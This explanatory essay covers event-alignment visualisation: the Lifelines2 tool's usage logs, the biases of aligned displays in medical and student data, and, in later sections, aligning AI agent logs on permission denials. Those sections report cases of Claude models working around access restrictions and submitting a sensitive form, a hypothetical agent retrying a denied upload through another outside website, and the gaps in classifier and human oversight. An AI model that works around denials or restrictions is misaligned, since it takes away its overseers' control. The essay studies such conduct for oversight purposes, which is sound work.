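| Action | Share of sessions | Average uses per session |
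|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 100% | 16.1 |
| Align | 87% | 3.9 |
| Filter | 68% | 6.0 |
| Rank | 42% | 0.6 |
| Show a temporal summary | 30% | 1.5 |
| Select a period in a temporal summary | 24% | 1.2 |

Alignment was also popular in the experiment, where participants usually aligned the records when they could. In the hospital sessions, people also changed the alignment repeatedly. Wang observed that when an alignment did not give them the information they wanted, they rephrased the question and chose another sentinel event. In the heparin study, for example, the time since admission to intensive care was useful for comparing hospital stays, but the five-to-nine-day limit started at the first dose of heparin.

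Some of the repeated alignments came from Ho's procedure, which required a new alignment for the first entry to intermediate care, the second, and so on, for every quarter. There is a spike in the logs in October 2009, when he and Wang began working through more than 15 files of room transfers. The average of 3.9 alignments per session therefore doesn't measure how many different questions analysts had.

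Wang was surprised by how much people scrolled through the records. They did so when they first opened a file, to check for missing data and errors such as drug orders dated after a patient's death, and again after aligning or filtering, to see what had changed. When applying a long series of filters, physicians often watched the temporal summary and the number of remaining patients, then returned to the individual records once they had time.

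Reading records also helped the physicians interpret the data. In the first heparin study, they noticed that platelets responded very differently depending on the type of heparin. They remembered that the database included the small doses nurses use to keep intravenous lines open, and removed those doses from the analysis. A bar chart that combined all types of heparin would have hidden the problem.

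However, the amount of scrolling reflects the program's layout as well as users' interest. Lifelines2 gave each event category its own line within a record, so only a few records fit on the screen, and users complained about the wasted space. With 300 patients, an analyst had to scroll to see most of them. Users could collapse records to save space but did so in only 8% of sessions.

The logs used the same file format as the patient data, so Wang could load them into Lifelines2 itself. Each session became a record, with its commands as events. He could then see how often people aligned records before filtering them, and how activity changed from month to month.

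This display also showed how much the project depended on its developer. There was no activity in July and August 2009, when Wang was away on an internship. The logs do not separate his commands from those of the physicians, and he operated the software for much of the hospital work. The logs therefore record how a small group explored data with an expert's help, and a physician working alone might use the software differently.

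### Design recommendations and later tools

Wang recommended that future tools for comparing many event histories include alignment and let analysts change the sentinel event quickly. He also recommended keeping the details of many records easy to access, even if the main view is a summary. An analyst who sees an odd bar in a chart should be able to see the records of the patients it represents without starting a new search.

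The case studies support the advice about details especially well. Ho found the exceptions to his step-up rule by looking at records his first query had selected. A summary would have given him a number without showing him that some patients did not belong.

Wang also recommended better overviews, including one that would summarize the most common sequences of events and reduce scrolling, and tools to keep a history of the analysis. Physicians often created a group, filtered it, changed their minds and went back, and the group names were not enough to remind them how they had made each one. In the heparin study, they also wanted to apply the same alignment and filters to several groups at once, which Lifelines2 could not do.

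Later Maryland tools addressed some of these problems. LifeFlow combines many records into one picture of their event sequences. Krist Wongsuphasawat, its main developer, got many of the ideas for it while looking after Lifelines2 during Wang's internship. The University of Maryland now directs visitors from the Lifelines2 project page to EventFlow, which can display intervals as well as point events and supports more advanced searches.

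Lifelines2 also became a plug-in for i2b2, the hospital query system that had supplied some of its first patient data. i2b2's *TimeAlign* page describes a tool with the same alignment, ranking and filtering, plus charts of events over time and comparisons between groups. A researcher can find patients through i2b2 and then examine the order of their diagnoses. Wang joined the wider i2b2 team after finishing his doctorate.

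The plug-in made these methods available to other hospitals that used i2b2. To install it, a researcher needed the i2b2 desktop program, had to copy a file into the right folder and might have to edit two configuration files. The i2b2 page gives no installation figures. At Washington Hospital Center, Ho told Wang after five months with Lifelines2 that he now approached clinical problems in terms of alignment, but "none of my coworkers does the same".

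## How an aligned display can mislead

Wang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2008 paper that medical databases contain hidden patterns that reveal cause and effect. They were more cautious about Lifelines2, which they meant for finding patterns that statistical analysis would then test.

An aligned display makes it tempting to skip that analysis, because an event that is common just after the line looks like a consequence of the sentinel event. In the contrast dye search, more frequent testing around the scan could also have explained the pattern. Missing records, bad time stamps and the analyst's own choice of groups can also produce a convincing pattern.

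### Records that disappear

The 2008 experiment used invented records of graduate students, but a later study used real ones from a department at the University of Maryland, where the faculty review every PhD student's progress each year. Wang and colleagues describe how an analyst used Lifelines2 to check whether working as a teaching assistant delays students. The analyst aligned the records on "advanced to candidacy", the milestone students reach when they propose a dissertation. Students who had taught for four or more semesters took about a year longer to reach it than those who had taught for three or fewer.

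Alignment removes records without the sentinel event, so the comparison left out every student who had not yet advanced. Suppose 20 students teach a lot and 20 teach a little. All 20 who teach a little advance after four years. Of the 20 who teach a lot, ten advance after four years and ten never do. The aligned display would show 30 students who all took four years and would omit the ten with the worst delays.

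The data also covered only current students, so of those who had entered six years earlier, it included only the ones who had not finished. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this could make the usual time to a milestone look longer than it was. It could also look shorter, since students who gave up after years without a proposal were missing too. Wang and colleagues said the results were preliminary and could not be shown to be true because of biases in the partial data.

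This kind of gap can reverse a medical finding. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a study that compared women already taking hormone therapy with women who were not. The therapy seemed to reduce heart disease, but a later randomized trial found it increased the risk. Women harmed early by the therapy were less likely to be in the first study's treatment group. When other researchers used the same data to compare women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they found an increase similar to the trial's.

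An aligned display should therefore show how many records it has dropped, for example "140 of 220 students shown". Aligning on a different event may bring them back. Every student's record included the start of graduate school, so aligning on that event would have kept the students who never advanced. No choice of event can recover students whose records are not in the file.

The number of dropped records doesn't show how they differ from the rest. Gotz, Sun and Cao (2016) explain in *Adaptive Contextualization* that a medical database can have tens of thousands of variables while a display usually shows fewer than 20, so a filter on one variable can change many others that nobody is looking at. Their program compares the selected records with the original set on every variable and lists the biggest changes first.

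*Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data* (Borland, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 1,732 hospital patients diagnosed with pain. Filtering for obesity left 227 patients, and the share with sleep apnea rose from 29% to 59%. If a drug then seemed to work badly in obese patients, sleep apnea might be the reason.

Their program, Cadence, measures each change with the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. For a yes-or-no variable with shares *p* and *q* in the two groups, the distance is:

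H = √( ½ [ (√*p* − √*q*)² + (√(1−*p*) − √(1−*q*))² ] )

For sleep apnea, the distance is about 0.22. Medical researchers who tried Cadence thought the comparison was useful but asked how much selection bias was too much, which the distance does not show. A tool like Lifelines2 could make the same comparison between the records an alignment keeps and the ones it drops.

Gotz and colleagues tested their 2016 program on 18 people, half of whom had the comparison feature. Those with the feature were significantly faster at two of the four timed tasks, both of which involved comparing whole data sets. The study gives weak evidence for the researchers' claim that people without the feature proceed with false confidence. That group was slightly more confident, but not significantly so, and both groups judged their final selection to be quite biased.

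Borland, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting*, later corrected the bias by weighting records differently, as pollsters do when their sample has too few young voters. In the obesity example, each patient with sleep apnea would count as about 0.49 of a patient and each of the others as about 1.72, which brings the share with apnea back to 29%. The method can correct only a few variables at a time. It becomes unreliable when a handful of patients stand in for many, so the program displays a "danger score" as a warning. Reweighting would not have helped with the students who never advanced, because the aligned group contained nobody like them.

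### Bars that shrink away from the line

The remaining records do not all cover the same stretch of relative time. If a data set ends on 31 December, a patient whose first scan was on 1 December has 30 days of data after the line, and one whose first scan was on 1 March has ten months. Fewer patients remain under observation farther from the line, so the bars of a temporal summary get shorter even if nothing about the patients has changed.

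Suppose 200 patients are on the screen, and 10% of those under observation have a high reading each month.

| Month after the line | Patients still observed | Patients with a high reading | Share of all 200 | Share of those observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 120 | 12 | 6% | 10% |
| 12 | 50 | 5 | 2.5% | 10% |

The "events per record" setting does not correct this, because it divides by all 200 patients, so the chart would still appear to show patients recovering over the year. On the left side, the bars grow toward the line as more records begin. The two sides can form a peak at the sentinel event that is due entirely to differences in how many records cover each period.

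A program can divide by the patients still under observation only if it knows when each patient's observation began and ended. The Lifelines2 file has no column for these dates. The last event in a record is a poor substitute for the end date, because a healthy patient can go for years without an event. An analyst could add "observation starts" and "observation ends" to each record as ordinary events, or look only at a period that every record covers.

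For an outcome that happens once, such as death, medical researchers use a *Kaplan-Meier* chart. *Visual Analysis of High-Dimensional Event Sequence Data via Dynamic Hierarchical Aggregation* (Gotz, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) links one to the event timeline in Cadence. At each point where patients die, the calculation finds the share of patients still under observation who survive, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose one of ten patients dies in the first month, four then leave the study, and one of the remaining five dies in the second month. Estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting two deaths out of all ten patients would give 80%.

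The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that people who leave have the same prospects as those who stay. This may be reasonable for patients whose records stop because the year ended, but it would be a bad assumption for students who left because they were making no progress.

### Late and repeated time stamps

A diagnosis is dated when someone records it, and a delay in recording can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose three patients each start a drug on the day an infection begins, and the hospital records the infection on the same day for the first patient, four days later for the second and nine days later for the third. If an analyst aligns the records on the recorded infection date, the drug starts appear at 0, −4 and −9 days. Two of the patients seem to have started the drug before they became infected, and the analyst might suspect that the drug caused the infection. A wrongly placed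 error label would shift an agent run in the same way.

Duplicate entries can also create a false pattern. If three members of staff record the same heart attack on three consecutive days, a display aligned on the first entry shows two more heart attacks within two days, which looks like a rapid relapse. An analyst can merge entries that are only a few days apart, but this may hide a real second attack.

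Wang's hospital data included seven patients who appeared to receive drugs after they had died, because one database lagged. These errors were noticeable because the order was impossible. The same lag in a living patient's record could move a drug order from before a test to after it, and nothing on the screen would look wrong. An impossible sequence is a reason to check everything from that database. If its entries can be a day late, a reader cannot tell from the display which of two events a few hours apart came first.

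It also helps to align on a second event that should happen at about the same time, such as the laboratory test that confirmed the infection. If the drug comes before the diagnosis but after the test, late recording of the diagnosis is a likely explanation.

### Recovery after an unusually bad year

The analyst in the student study also examined whether the annual review was helping. Each review marked a student as "On Target", "Concerned" or "Very Concerned". The analyst aligned the records on each student's first "Concerned", and Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of these students no longer had that mark the following year.

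This does not show that the review helped. Suppose the review has no effect, and every student has a 25% chance of a "Concerned" each year. Then 75% of students with a "Concerned" this year will not have one next year. The chart would still look impressive, because the analyst aligned it on each student's first "Concerned". No student has one before the line, every student has one at the line, and only a quarter have one a year later.

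The real figure may also make students' progress look better than it was, because the data did not include students who left the program after a bad review. Some students who lost the "Concerned" mark could have moved to "Very Concerned".

The recovery in the invented example is *regression to the mean*. When an analyst selects people because one measurement was extreme, their next measurement will usually be closer to the average, since part of the extreme value was temporary. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, shows how large the effect can be, using two years of costs for chronically ill members of a health plan. Members in the most expensive fifth cost an average of about $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year, depending on their disease, and about $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The plan had no program for these diseases at the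 time, but if it had started one, people would probably have credited the program with the drop.

For measurements that follow a bell curve, the expected change is:

change = *C* × *σ* × (1 − *ρ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, *C* is how many standard deviations the selected group's average lies from the overall average, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two measurements. In Linden's simulation, costs have a standard deviation of $1,350, and *C* is about 1.4 for the most expensive fifth. With no treatment, that group's costs fall by about $1,417 if the correlation is 0.25 and by $472 if it is 0.75.

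The formula can be far off when the data is skewed. Linden also looked at 118 people who took a health survey twice with no treatment in between. Those with the lowest scores improved by 8.3 points, while the formula predicted 3.4. A comparison group is safer than the formula. The department used database queries to decide which students were falling behind. If it still has records from before the reviews began, it could run the same queries on them and see how many of those students recovered without a review.

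The analyst could also align on an event unrelated to how students were doing, such as the date the department introduced the review, and then compare all the students before and after that date, instead of only those who had just had a bad year. Linden also suggests selecting people by the average of several measurements, so that one unlucky result matters less.

*Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a case close to alignment, in which a company enrolls patients who had a heart attack the year before and then takes credit when their costs fall. The costs would have fallen anyway, because the hospital stay was over and many of them had probably already had an operation to open or bypass a blocked artery.

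### Groups defined by a later event

One study found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes a reanalysis that found no significant difference. An actor has to live long enough to win, and one who dies at 30 without an award is counted among the less successful actors.

The years before the award are called *immortal time*, because nobody in the group of winners could have died during them. Counting those years in the winners' favor produces an error called *immortal time bias*. It can easily arise when an analyst aligns records on one event and groups them by a later one.

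Suppose 100 patients leave the hospital, and 20% of those still alive die each month whatever treatment they receive. In the first month, 20 die. Doctors then give a useless drug to 40 of the 80 survivors. In the second month, eight of the 40 users die, and so do eight of the 40 others. If the analyst aligns on leaving the hospital and splits the records by whether the patient ever received the drug, the result is:

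| Group | Patients | Deaths in two months | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Never received it | 60 | 28 | 47% |

The drug seems to cut deaths by more than half. All 20 early deaths are in the second group, because those patients died before anyone could give them the drug.

In *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, Suissa (2012) found this error in a Canadian study of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease. The study followed 22,620 patients after they left the hospital and classified anyone who filled a prescription within 90 days as a user from the first day. The death rate was 29% lower among users than among non-users. Suissa reworked the comparison with rounded numbers, assuming that users waited 45 days on average to fill their first prescription.

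| | Users | Non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 1,400 | |
| Person-years, with the wait counted as use | 9,000 | 9,000 | |
| Deaths per 100 person-years | 11.1 | 15.6 | 0.71 |
| Person-years, with the wait counted as non-use | 7,500 | 10,500 | |
| Deaths per 100 person-years | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1.00 |

Moving 1,500 person-years from one column to the other removes the whole benefit. The exact result depends on the assumed 45 days, but Suissa found the same thing in real records of 979 Saskatchewan patients, where the ratio rose from 0.69 to 1.00. A later randomized trial of 6,112 patients found that the steroid did not reduce deaths.

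The student study has a similar flaw. A student who advances after three semesters cannot have taught for four semesters before advancing. Six hypothetical students might all teach every semester until they advance, which takes them 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 7 semesters. The three who taught for three semesters or fewer took 2.7 semesters on average, and the other three took 6. The students who taught for more semesters appear much slower to advance, although all six taught at the same rate.

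Wang and colleagues acknowledge that teaching might be a symptom of delay instead of its cause, but say this does not reduce its value for prediction. This overstates its predictive value, because nobody knows that a student will teach for four semesters until at least four semesters have passed. A fairer test would take the students who had not advanced after two years, group them by how much they had taught so far, and compare how much longer each group took to advance.

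The heparin study may have the same problem. Its narrowest group included only patients with a positive test at least five days after the first dose. A patient who went home on the third day would normally not have qualified, so the group excluded most of the shortest stays. Some of the increase in length of stay that the physicians expected in the narrower groups would have appeared even if heparin had done no harm.

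*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) shows that cutting out the immortal time is not enough, using the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. In the example of the useless drug, an analyst might start counting on the day users get the drug and on the day everyone else leaves the hospital. In the first month of each count, 20% of users die (8 of 40), compared with 33% of the others (20 of 60), because the early deaths are still all in the second group.

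The fair comparison starts both groups at the end of the first month, when all 80 patients were alive and the doctors chose whom to treat, and gives 20% for each group. Hansford and colleagues recommend designing such comparisons like randomized trials, in which a patient qualifies, joins a group and starts being counted at the same moment. In one study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the careless method made a treatment appear to reduce the rate of the outcome by 44%. The method that imitated a trial found no clear benefit, in line with the actual trial.

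If an analyst using Lifelines2 aligns on the first dose of a drug, the untreated patients have no anchor and disappear. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* notes that researchers often struggle to choose a starting time for people who never received a treatment. One solution is to pair each treated patient with a similar patient who was still alive and untreated after the same number of days, then add an artificial event called "comparison date" to the second patient's record. Wang similarly added the spring clock changes to patients' records. The treated patients' first doses would need the same event name so that the program could align both groups on it.

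A display can also help choose the similar patients. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024) describes a design with one chart for the selected records, one for similar records outside the selection, and one for the rest. The match can only be as good as the data, so if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the treated group will do better even when both groups start at the right time.

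## Agent runs as event records, and alignment on permission requests

The software that runs an AI agent usually logs the three things Lifelines2 needs for each event. For example, the reference page *monitoring usage* for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, lists a session ID, an event name and a time stamp for every event.

Part of an invented run might look like this in the Lifelines2 format, with the dates left out.

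| Run ID | Event category | Time | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| run-07 | File edited | 10:02:11 | Settings file |
| run-07 | Test failed | 10:03:40 | 2 of 31 tests |
| run-07 | Permission requested | 10:04:05 | Delete a folder |
| run-07 | Permission denied | 10:09:30 | By the user |
| run-07 | File edited | 10:09:52 | Settings file |

Someone has to write a program to convert the log, and must first decide where a run begins. A Claude Code session can include several tasks, each a separate run. Each user prompt has an ID in the log, so the program could split a session by prompt. But if the second prompt only corrects the first, this would record one attempt as two runs.

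Long commands need two events, a start and an end, because Lifelines2 accepts only point events. Claude Code logs a command's result and duration when the command finishes. If a test finished at 10:14 after four minutes, the converter can add a "test started" event at 10:10.

Agents can also do several things at once, and the sequence filter in Lifelines2 cannot order events with the same time stamp. Claude Code numbers its events, so the converter can tell which of two tied events came later and add a millisecond to its time stamp. The numbers can't replace the time stamps, because they restart from zero when a user resumes a session in a new process.

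The converted record leaves out most of the run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) divide each step into the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took and the result. They note that an agent fixing a software issue often takes more than 40 steps. A long task can exceed 100,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and most of that text is irrelevant to any given failure. A row of triangles can show reviewers where to look, but they still need to open the full text of a step, as LifeLines users could open the document behind a line.

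### Seconds, steps and tokens

Seconds are the obvious unit of time, and they include the agent's wait for a person. Suppose two agents ask for permission and then do the same work, but one user answers in ten seconds and the other answers after lunch. If the runs are aligned on the permission request, the same work appears much later in the second run.

| Event | Run X (min:sec) | Run Y (min:sec) |
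|---|---|---|
| Permission requested | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Permission granted | 0:10 | 50:00 |
| Test passed | 1:10 | 51:00 |
| Work submitted | 2:10 | 52:00 |

If the 52 minutes of run Y fill a screen 1,000 pixels wide, all of run X fits into about 42 pixels. Aligning on the answer instead of the request puts both submissions two minutes after it, but any later waits would still misalign the events that follow them.

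A better solution is to subtract the waiting. Claude Code can produce detailed traces which, as Anthropic describes them, time the wait for permission separately from the execution of the command. If the anchor is at time *a* and the agent spent a total of *w* waiting between the anchor and an event at time *t*, then:

working time = (*t* − *a*) − *w*

Subtracting the wait assumes that the agent does nothing else during it. If a second agent continues part of the task, the subtraction removes time spent working. The traces are also optional, and without them the display can show only when the wait ended, because the ordinary log records the time of the decision but not of the request.

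Even working time can make similar runs look different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that a more capable model may finish the same work faster, and that agents working in parallel shorten the elapsed time. One Anthropic model had a mode that produced text 2.5 times as fast. When runs are measured in seconds, a difference between two models could therefore reflect their speed more than their behavior.

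Counting steps avoids both problems. In runs X and Y, the test is the first step after the answer and the submission is the second. Lifelines2 accepts only dates and times, but an analyst can write step 12 as the twelfth day after an arbitrary date. But steps can vary greatly in size. Reading one line of a file counts the same as a three-hour computation, and an agent that combines three commands into one appears to do less.

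Tokens measure how much text the model handled. Claude Code logs input and output tokens separately for each request to the model. Total input is a poor clock because the model normally processes the conversation again at every request. Ten requests in a 50,000-token conversation add up to 500,000 input tokens, even if they add almost nothing new. Output tokens are better, but they don't reflect time spent waiting for a slow test or an unresponsive server.

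Steps are probably the best unit for questions about what an agent did after a denial, while seconds suit questions about delays. If a website failed at 2 p.m. and disrupted every run at once, the reviewer should view the runs in calendar time, without aligning them.

### Categories, and who decides what happened

Claude Code runs most commands through a tool called Bash. Its log includes the command itself only if an administrator turns on extra detail. Otherwise, listing the files in a folder and deleting the folder both appear as "Bash", so aligning runs on the first "Bash" event would be almost useless.

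Using the full text of each command as its category would be just as bad. Two hundred runs might contain thousands of different commands, most of which occur only once, so few runs would share a sentinel event. It would be more practical to use about ten categories based on purpose, such as "file read", "file deleted" and "test failed". Thirty categories, each on its own line, would leave room for only one or two runs on the screen. The exact command can go in the note.

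Software can log a command, a failed test or a permission request as it happens, but someone has to decide afterward that a step was a mistake. Two reviewers may pick different steps, or disagree about whether there was a mistake. A category such as "deleted the wrong file" combines a logged event, the deletion, with a judgment that the file was the wrong one. Including the reviewer's name in the category, as in "mistake (reviewer A)", would help readers tell judgments from logged events.

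A permission request is a good sentinel event because nobody has to judge whether it occurred. The software holds back an action until it gets an answer, and it logs the answer with an exact time. But the converter needs to check whether a person gave the answer, because Claude Code logs a decision both when a user answers and when a saved setting is applied automatically. An analyst who treats every decision as a request to a person will include requests that nobody saw.

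Products also record denials differently. Claude Code logs a rejection both when the user chooses "No" and when the user dismisses the question, and a separate field records which of the two happened. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, logs decisions as approved, denied or aborted, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). In Cowork, another Anthropic product, the software also denies an action if its automated safety check cannot run, so that denial shows only that the check was unavailable. Separate categories for denials by a person, an automated check, a fixed rule and a technical failure would distinguish these cases.

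A denied action never runs, so it has no result in the Claude Code log. A converter that reads only results would miss every denial.

### Six runs aligned on the first denied request

Suppose 40 agents each get the same task of writing a sales report and uploading it to a company's shared folder. In six runs, someone denies at least one permission request. The reviewer aligns these runs on the first denial and measures time in steps.

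| Run | Step of first denial | Just before | Denied request | Next step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Upload failed | Upload to an outside website | Tells the user about the failed upload and ends | Stopped |
| 2 | 41 | Upload failed | Upload to an outside website | Makes the same request, and the user approves | Asked again |
| 3 | 14 | Upload failed | Upload to an outside website | Tries to upload to a second outside website | Another route |
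| 4 | 22 | Disk full | Delete last year's reports | Saves the report in another permitted folder | Another route |
| 5 | 63 | Upload failed | Change who can use the shared folder | Tells the user about the failed upload and ends | Stopped |
| 6 | 17 | Disk full | Delete last year's reports | Asks to delete only temporary files, and the user approves | Asked again |

The denials occur anywhere from step 9 to step 63, so lining up the runs from the start would scatter them. With the denials aligned, the reviewer can see that a failed upload came just before four of the six. The shared folder may need fixing more urgently than the permission rules. To check this, the reviewer should look at the other 34 runs. If the upload failed in those too, the failure alone does not explain why agents made the denied requests.

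The steps after the denial are harder to interpret. The agents in runs 3 and 4 both took another route, but the one in run 3 was still trying to send company data outside the company, while the one in run 4 found a permitted way to finish the task. The agents in runs 2 and 6 both asked again, but one repeated its request and the other asked for something narrower. The log records what each agent did next, but a reviewer has to decide whether the agent respected the denial.

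Finding another route may be what the designers intended. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, an automated check called a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after a denial, the agent is told to look for a safer path and not to try to get around the block, so run 4 is a success by that standard.

The software can also end a run. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode escalates to a person, or terminates the run if the agent is running without a user interface. On the display, a terminated run would look like one in which the agent gave up, so the converter should give "ended by software" its own category.

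What agents do after meeting a restriction deserves close attention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and systems. In some cases, Claude got around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee, and in others, limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic calls most of the cases "persistence", meaning that Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the limit instead of stopping.

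The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. It also thought clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of the failures. The report shows that this behavior occurs during ordinary tasks, but not how often, because it only collects known cases.

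Many of these restrictions were not permission requests. When a website refuses access, the agent's log shows a failed action, with no question to the user. A reviewer studying persistence should therefore also align on a category such as "access refused". In another group of cases in the report, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and these submissions may not have followed any refusal.

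### How people answer, and how often they interrupt

Whether a run contains a denial depends on the user as well as the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account of auto mode. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

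An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

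The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The company also has a commercial interest in auto mode. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to argue that people read these requests carefully.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, but it is consistent with answering becoming a habit. People could therefore deny a dangerous request in a short run and approve it in a long one, even if the two agents behaved identically. The number of denials depends on how closely people read the requests, much as the number of high creatinine readings depended on how often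 doctors ordered tests.

The number of requests matters too. If users deny 3% of requests and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one denial in *n* requests is:

1 − 0.97^*n*

This is 14% for a run with five requests and 46% for a run with 20, so aligning on a denial will tend to keep the runs with many requests.

An approval is also weak evidence that an action was safe. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference could come from the kind of work they did.

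People who stop approving each action may still be watching. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of *turns*, the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. They may also give it harder tasks, which would need more correction.

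An interruption could serve as a sentinel event, since the user must have had some reason for it, but the reasons vary. Among 500,000 interruptions classified by a model, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user had already received enough help. Aligning on interruptions would put all of these at the same line.

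Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, so denials by a person are likely to become rarer, and more of the denials in future logs will come from the classifier. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, a run with 500 harmless actions would contain about two false denials, and the first denial could easily be one of them.

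The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. None of the missed actions would have produced a denial for a reviewer to align on.

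### Runs in which the agent never asked

The main weakness of permission requests as anchors is that the display omits runs in which the agent should have asked for permission but did not. Those runs have no anchor, and they may be the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

Runs often contain no permission request because of the user's settings. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about Bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A display aligned on permission requests would therefore show mostly runs with stricter settings.

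Using a different sentinel event can recover many of the missing runs. The reviewer lists the types of action that ought to require permission, such as deleting files or uploading data to an outside website, and aligns each run on the agent's first attempt at any of them, whether or not anyone received a request. The reviewer uses attempts instead of completed actions because a denied action never runs.

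Suppose that users denied at least one request in six of the 40 sales report runs and approved every request in another 14. In eight more runs, the agent deleted or uploaded files without requesting permission, because a saved setting allowed it. In the other 12, the agent attempted nothing on the list.

| Sentinel event | Runs on the screen |
|---|---|
| First denied request | 6 |
| First request to a person | 20 |
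| First attempt at a listed action | 28 |

The reviewer can compare what agents did after a denial, after an approval and when nobody was asked, because Claude Code logs a decision even when a setting approves the action automatically. The reviewer still cannot conclude that a denial caused what followed, since people may deny the riskier requests.

The list should exist before the reviewer starts reading, or the reviewer may add whatever looks suspicious. Auto mode has more than 20 default rules, which are a possible starting point. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unverified sources, bypassing review, and affecting other people's work. A converter can recognize many deletions from the command alone, but telling whether an agent is about to cancel a colleague's job is harder and may require judgment.

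Some attempts won't match anything on the list. If an agent writes and runs a script that deletes files, the log may show only "file created" and "script run". The first listed action can also be trivial. If an agent deletes a temporary file at step 5 and an important folder at step 80, aligning on the first deletion would put the second far to the right. Aligning on every attempt would bring the second deletion into view, but the display would repeat the run once for each attempt.

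A reviewer may also miss agents that did ask. In 11% of the cases where Claude Code stops work on its own, it does so to get approval or confirmation. If it asks in an ordinary message, the log may contain no permission event. An agent that wrote "Should I delete last year's reports?" and waited for an answer could then look like one that never asked. A reviewer can add a category for such questions, but someone has to read the messages to find them.

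The remaining 12 runs have no listed attempt. Most may be harmless, but the only way to find out is to read some of them. Reading five chosen at random would take less time than reading all 12, and could reveal a type of action that belongs on the list.

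## The first error in an agent run as the alignment point

A reviewer who wants to know why runs failed may align them on the first error. But "first error" can mean several different steps, and these steps can be far apart in the same run.

In one run, an agent was trying to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. At step 6 it began looking in the wrong part of the code, and at step 17 it stated its wrong diagnosis in full. It first edited the code at step 23, and the first sign of failure after that edit came at step 31.

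| Meaning of "first error" | Step in this run | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 6 | Restart the agent many times from different points in the run |
| First mistake | 17, 20 or 49 | Ask people or AI judges to read the run |
| First symptom | 31 | Search the log for error messages and failed tests |

The *first symptom* is the first visible sign of failure. The *first mistake* is the earliest step that a human or an AI judge marks as wrong. In this run, three AI judges chose step 17, a fourth chose step 49, and a person chose step 20. The *decisive step* is the step where the agent's measured chance of success falls most.

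### Measuring the chance of success

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the Matplotlib run in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Their measure is the *prefix value*, V(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the history of the run up to and including step *t*. It is the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from that point with the steps it has left. The effect of a single step is the difference between the values before and after it:

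drop at step *t* = V(*h*ₜ₋₁) − V(*h*ₜ)

The Matplotlib agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when the researchers restarted it after step 5, but in none of 32 when they restarted it after step 6, a drop of about 28 percentage points. The action at step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had settled on the wrong idea about where the bug was.

An invented run of four steps shows how the drops add up.

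| Step | Chance of success afterward | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | | |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 10 points | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 30 points | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 10 points | 20% |

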